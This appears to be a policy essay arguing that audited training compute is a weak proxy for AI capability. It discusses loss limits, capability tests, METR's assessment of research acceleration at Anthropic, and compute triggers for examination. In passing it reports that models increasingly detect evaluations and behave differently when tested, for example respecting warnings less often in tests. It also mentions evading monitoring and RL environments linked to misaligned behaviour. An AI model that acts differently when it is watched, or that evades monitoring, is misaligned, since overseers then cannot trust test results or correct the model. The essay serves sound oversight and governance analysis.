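Ansari also reviews twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use. Commercial providers already run the basic technology for fifteen. None is adequate against a state that runs its own models, and methods that depend on cloud companies become less effective when people run models on their own hardware. These controls could limit what customers do with a model, but a regulator would still need to test the model with several different amounts of compute to learn what it can do.

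### Dependence on a strong base model

Defenders of compute measures can reply that all of these methods need a good pretrained model to start from. For reinforcement learning, this follows from the advantage formula. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, so training has no signal favoring one over another. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts is 93% for a model that gets the question right 15.6% of the time, but only 1.6% for a model that gets it right once in a thousand attempts.

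Experiments also suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed budget between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5% at small budgets and rose to 32% at larger ones, once pretraining had made the model good enough to benefit. For larger models, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed with more reinforcement learning, and sometimes fell slightly. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning.

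Distillation needs a capable teacher and works better with a larger student. Extra inference can do little for a model that lacks the underlying skill, as shown by the small gain from taking a vote among 64 GPT-4o answers. Epoch AI therefore still considers training compute useful for choosing which models to examine, and expects the developers that spend the most on it to keep producing the most capable models.

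This is a good argument for keeping compute reports, but it doesn't show that the base model has to be above a legal threshold, or that the company adding the new skills has to pay for the base model's training. Cursor started from Moonshot's open model, and DeepSeek's student models started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and pretraining R1's base model took about a third of the compute set by the European threshold.

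## When a verified input gives a wrong picture of the outcome

Training compute is a proxy for what training achieved. People measure it because they think it tracks that outcome, which is harder to measure. An audit can make the compute figure more accurate without making it a better guide to the outcome, just as an auditor can certify exactly how much a school spent without learning whether its pupils can read.

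The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the statistics of this in 1904. In its simplest form:

r_reported = r_true × √q

Here r_true is the correlation between the compute developers used and their models' capability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The variable q is the share of the variation in reported compute that reflects real differences in compute, and r_reported is the correlation a regulator would find between reported compute and capability.

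With illustrative values of 0.7 for r_true and 0.8 for q, r_reported is 0.63, and the reports account for 39% of the variation in capability. A perfect audit raises q to 1, r_reported to 0.7 and the share to 49%. The other 51% comes from data, training methods and everything else a FLOP count leaves out, so more auditing cannot reduce it. The formula assumes random errors, and deliberate understatement could lower the correlation further.

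Verifying a developer's compute figure can even leave a regulator worse off. A regulator who distrusts the figure will probably want to test the model, but may not bother once an inspector has certified the figure.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy often tracks an outcome less closely once people start using the proxy to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975, and it became known as Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

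In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, choosing the highest value of a proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. If compute and capability have a correlation of 0.7, a model two standard deviations above average in compute will typically be only 1.4 standard deviations above average in capability. A regulator who assumed that the largest training run of the year had produced the most capable model would therefore often pick a developer that had trained inefficiently. This would happen even if every figure were exact and nobody were trying to mislead the regulator.

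The extremal form occurs at values outside the range in which people observed the relationship. A curve fitted to runs of up to 10^25 FLOP may not hold at 10^28. Developers might run short of good text at that scale and gain less than the curve predicts, or the model might acquire abilities that no smaller model had.

The causal form arises when two things are correlated partly because a third causes both. Companies that buy the most chips also tend to hire the best researchers and collect the best data, so some of the correlation between compute and capability comes from those advantages. Halving such a company's compute would weaken its models less than you would expect from the correlation. Ho and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing models within the same family.

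Finally, in the adversarial form, people respond to the proxy in ways that serve their own aims. A company that would rather avoid oversight has a reason to focus on improvements that a FLOP count does not capture, and it can do this openly while reporting its compute honestly. If enough companies do this, models just below a threshold will become more capable than older models trained with the same amount of compute, and the data that justified the threshold will no longer describe them.

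An audit of the figure protects against false reports, but all four forms can occur when every report is true.

### When auditing an input works

Input audits work best when the outcome requires the input, little else can replace that input, a given amount of it produces roughly the same outcome from year to year, and inspectors can observe all of it.

Nuclear safeguards come close to meeting these conditions. Under them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and even a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set it off. There are few substitutes for these two materials. Neptunium and americium could in principle be used, and the IAEA monitors them separately.

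Because of this, the IAEA can define its threshold for concern as a mass. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material with which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that skilled designers could manage with far less and that the IAEA should lower its plutonium figure to about one kilogram. The amount of material needed for a weapon is also disputed, but after half a century of weapons design the figures differed by a factor of about eight.

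The fourth condition causes the most trouble. Inspectors add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, subtract its shipments and closing stock, and check whether any material is missing. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Undeclared material is even harder to detect. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly confirmed Iraq's declared stocks while Iraq was working on undeclared enrichment. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples, since enrichment tends to leave detectable particles.

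A perfect count of a country's plutonium can rule out a bomb, because a bomb requires enough fissile material, but it would not show that the country was building one. A compute audit would be most valuable if it could rule out training outcomes in the same way.

Training compute only partly meets the first condition. Every leading model trained from scratch so far has used a great deal of computing, but a company can start from weights someone else has trained. It can also copy a finished model with almost no computing, whereas a country that wants a second bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium.

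Training compute is much easier to replace than plutonium. Better data, better methods, a stronger model's answers and more computing at the time of use can all substitute for some of it. The amount of compute needed for a given capability also changes much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold improvement a year, it falls eightfold in about 14 months, a change as large as the whole range in dispute for plutonium.

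Inspectors can count chips, but they are trying to measure what the chips did. Plutonium that they overlook is still there months later, whereas computation that they overlook can be measured afterwards only if somebody kept records.

Compute comes closest to meeting the conditions over short periods and for very large runs. If auditors had accounted for nearly all the chips in a country, they could reasonably conclude that nobody there had pretrained a model with 10^27 FLOP in the past three months, but not that nobody had obtained a dangerous model in that time.

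### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

One response is to measure something closer to the outcome, such as pretraining loss. In a November 2026 article for OpenAI, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

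Pachocki expresses loss as log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave the token that came next. He measures it on OpenAI's own program code, which the models have not seen in training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, or a geometric mean probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40%. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, or 47%, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

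A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because a better pretraining method lowers a model's loss even when compute stays the same. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many such methods in quick succession as soon as 2027. A METR employee quoted by the AI blogger thezvi also considers loss a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

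Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of loss as a measure of progress. Developers use different test data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The difficulty of comparison is partly technical. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and a model that predicts longer tokens will have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well. One remedy is to convert loss into bits per byte:

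bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

L is the loss and b is the average number of bytes per token. A loss of 0.8 with four-byte tokens and a loss of 1.0 with five-byte tokens both equal about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 base model with OpenAI's directly because both models use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. MAI-2's loss was 0.819. Anthropic has also published a loss curve, but it used its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says that the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, but not their heights.

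The unknown floor makes it hard to tell how large a step a limit permits. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 19% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.40, and 44% if it is 0.60. With the exponent of 0.15 used earlier to illustrate the scaling law, a developer that kept its method the same would need about 4 times as much compute in the first case and 46 times in the second. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

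### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

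He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家 reports these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The gap is probably too large to be noise, since Epoch AI's own index gives GPT-4o a score of 128.8, with a range of about 124 to 131. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

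OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat for a long time, and thezvi points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet METR's estimate of how long a programmer would need for the tasks each model could complete rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, a factor of 90 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An inspector who verified every loss figure in that period would have recorded almost no progress.

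The second drawback Kaplan raises follows from Goodhart's law. A developer could have a worse loss figure without a weaker model, so it would give up almost nothing by avoiding a limit this way. The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train.

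Test results from Anthropic's recent models give some support to the third point. Models with more pretraining scored lower on the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes such results harder to interpret.

His example is a strong argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements", and had already named reasoning as something loss does not measure.

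They disagree more deeply about what a limit is for. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later techniques draw them out. On that view, a limit could reasonably stop GPT-4.5 before it stops o3, because GPT-4.5 might have become stronger than o3 with the same reinforcement learning. But a limit on potential is useful only if somebody can estimate how much ability later training could add. Later training added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, at almost the same loss, and nobody could have predicted that gain from the loss curve.

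Using two measures would have avoided the mistake. If a rule had required closer examination of any model with a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 140, GPT-4.5 would have met the first test, o1 and o3 the second, and GPT-4o neither. But OpenAI measures loss on private code, and Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, so an auditor would have to rely on the companies for both and could not check either against an electricity bill. Measures closer to capability also usually become available later. A developer can measure loss only during or after pretraining, and final capability only once the model exists.

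### Capability tests

Testing the finished model is the most direct way to learn what it can do. Tests capture improvements from every source, including better data and reinforcement learning, and the examiner does not need to know how the developer achieved them.

But METR can measure a model precisely only if its test set contains some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and the set has too few tasks that good models can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's estimate of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. METR's tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much office work.

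Using several measures of progress helps somewhat. Epoch AI looked at four and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, but it could not determine the exact rate because several curves fitted the data well.

Testing how a model will behave is also hard, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

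Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track capability after all training is finished, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposes that companies wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor.

### Measures of research speed

A company whose AI systems help with its research may improve its models faster without using more training compute. To track this, Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August, Claude has led 26% of the work and taken part in more than 90%. These figures depend on where Anthropic draws the line between leading a task and helping with it. Anthropic also found that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work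 in one week of July. An auditor could check that figure with the kind of job log Dean and Larsen propose.

Asking employees is easier but less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and faster work by individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

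Even careful company reports can leave out important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

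Outsiders can rarely check such statements. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims from 12 AI developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% using the information released with them. The main obstacles were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the material the developers had used.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had let METR's staff inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, they investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

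Passages from the report that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces list what METR saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- past data on efficiency and model strength in both pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas, and spending on AI agents
- staff numbers, surveys and the amount of code written
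- internal analyses and documents on research that AI systems did on their own

METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project agreed with the estimate. The main published evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

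METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was much more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may well have kept growing, but not fast enough to explain why capability was rising twice as fast as before. A regulator who received perfectly verified compute figures throughout the year would therefore have seen no sign of the acceleration in them.

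The estimate could be too high or too low. METR notes that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Readers cannot settle this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

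Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern for many audits of this kind, because evidence of why a company's models are improving often shows others how to improve theirs. A chip-hour total reveals much less, so an auditor can publish it without helping competitors very much.

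In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not have reached either judgement from a compute figure.

Anthropic announced a separate arrangement on 15 October that gives six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. If the architecture exclusion covers the number of parameters, METR could not use the parameter formula to check Anthropic's training totals. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require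 narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its approval to publish. Some experts question the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose who reviews them.

### Compute as a trigger for closer examination

Regulators can still have reason to collect compute figures. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI defend compute mainly as a way to choose which models to examine, and a measure can be good enough for that purpose even if it provides little information about any one model.

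A proxy with many exceptions can still save examiners a lot of work. In an invented example, developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them have some dangerous ability, and examiners have time to examine 30. If the examiners chose at random, they would find 1.5 of the dangerous models on average. If they chose the 30 with the most training compute and these included 8 of the 10, they would find more than five times as many, although the other 22 models they examined would not have the ability.

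A trigger also needs less precision than a limit. A regulator worried about runs of 10^26 FLOP could start examining models at 3 × 10^25. If a developer then understated a 10^26 run by a factor of three, it would still report 3.3 × 10^25 and face an examination. The lower threshold would cover more models, and some of their developers would bear the cost of an unnecessary examination.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law should also be weaker. A company has a strong reason to stay below a threshold if crossing it means stopping work, but less reason if crossing it only means that the model will be tested. This advantage shrinks if testing is slow or expensive, or if the same threshold triggers many other legal duties, as it does in the EU's AI Act.

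Another advantage of compute is that developers can report it when they plan a run, which gives a regulator time to arrange access, agree on tests and recruit specialists before there is a model to examine.

It is dangerous to treat a model below the trigger as safe. In the invented example, two dangerous models would go unexamined, the ones whose developers had achieved the most with the least compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below a trigger at 10^26 FLOP. A regulator therefore needs other grounds for examining a model, such as an unusually high test score, a strong base model that another company has trained further, or evidence that a developer's research is speeding up. The European Commission can already designate a model below its compute threshold, but it has to learn about the model first.

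METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. Using that as a rough guide, examining each of the 30 models as thoroughly would take about 18 people working full-time for a year, assuming 46 working weeks. The European evaluation unit had 36 people in August, so it could just manage this alongside its other work. Examining all 200 models would take about 120 full-time people.
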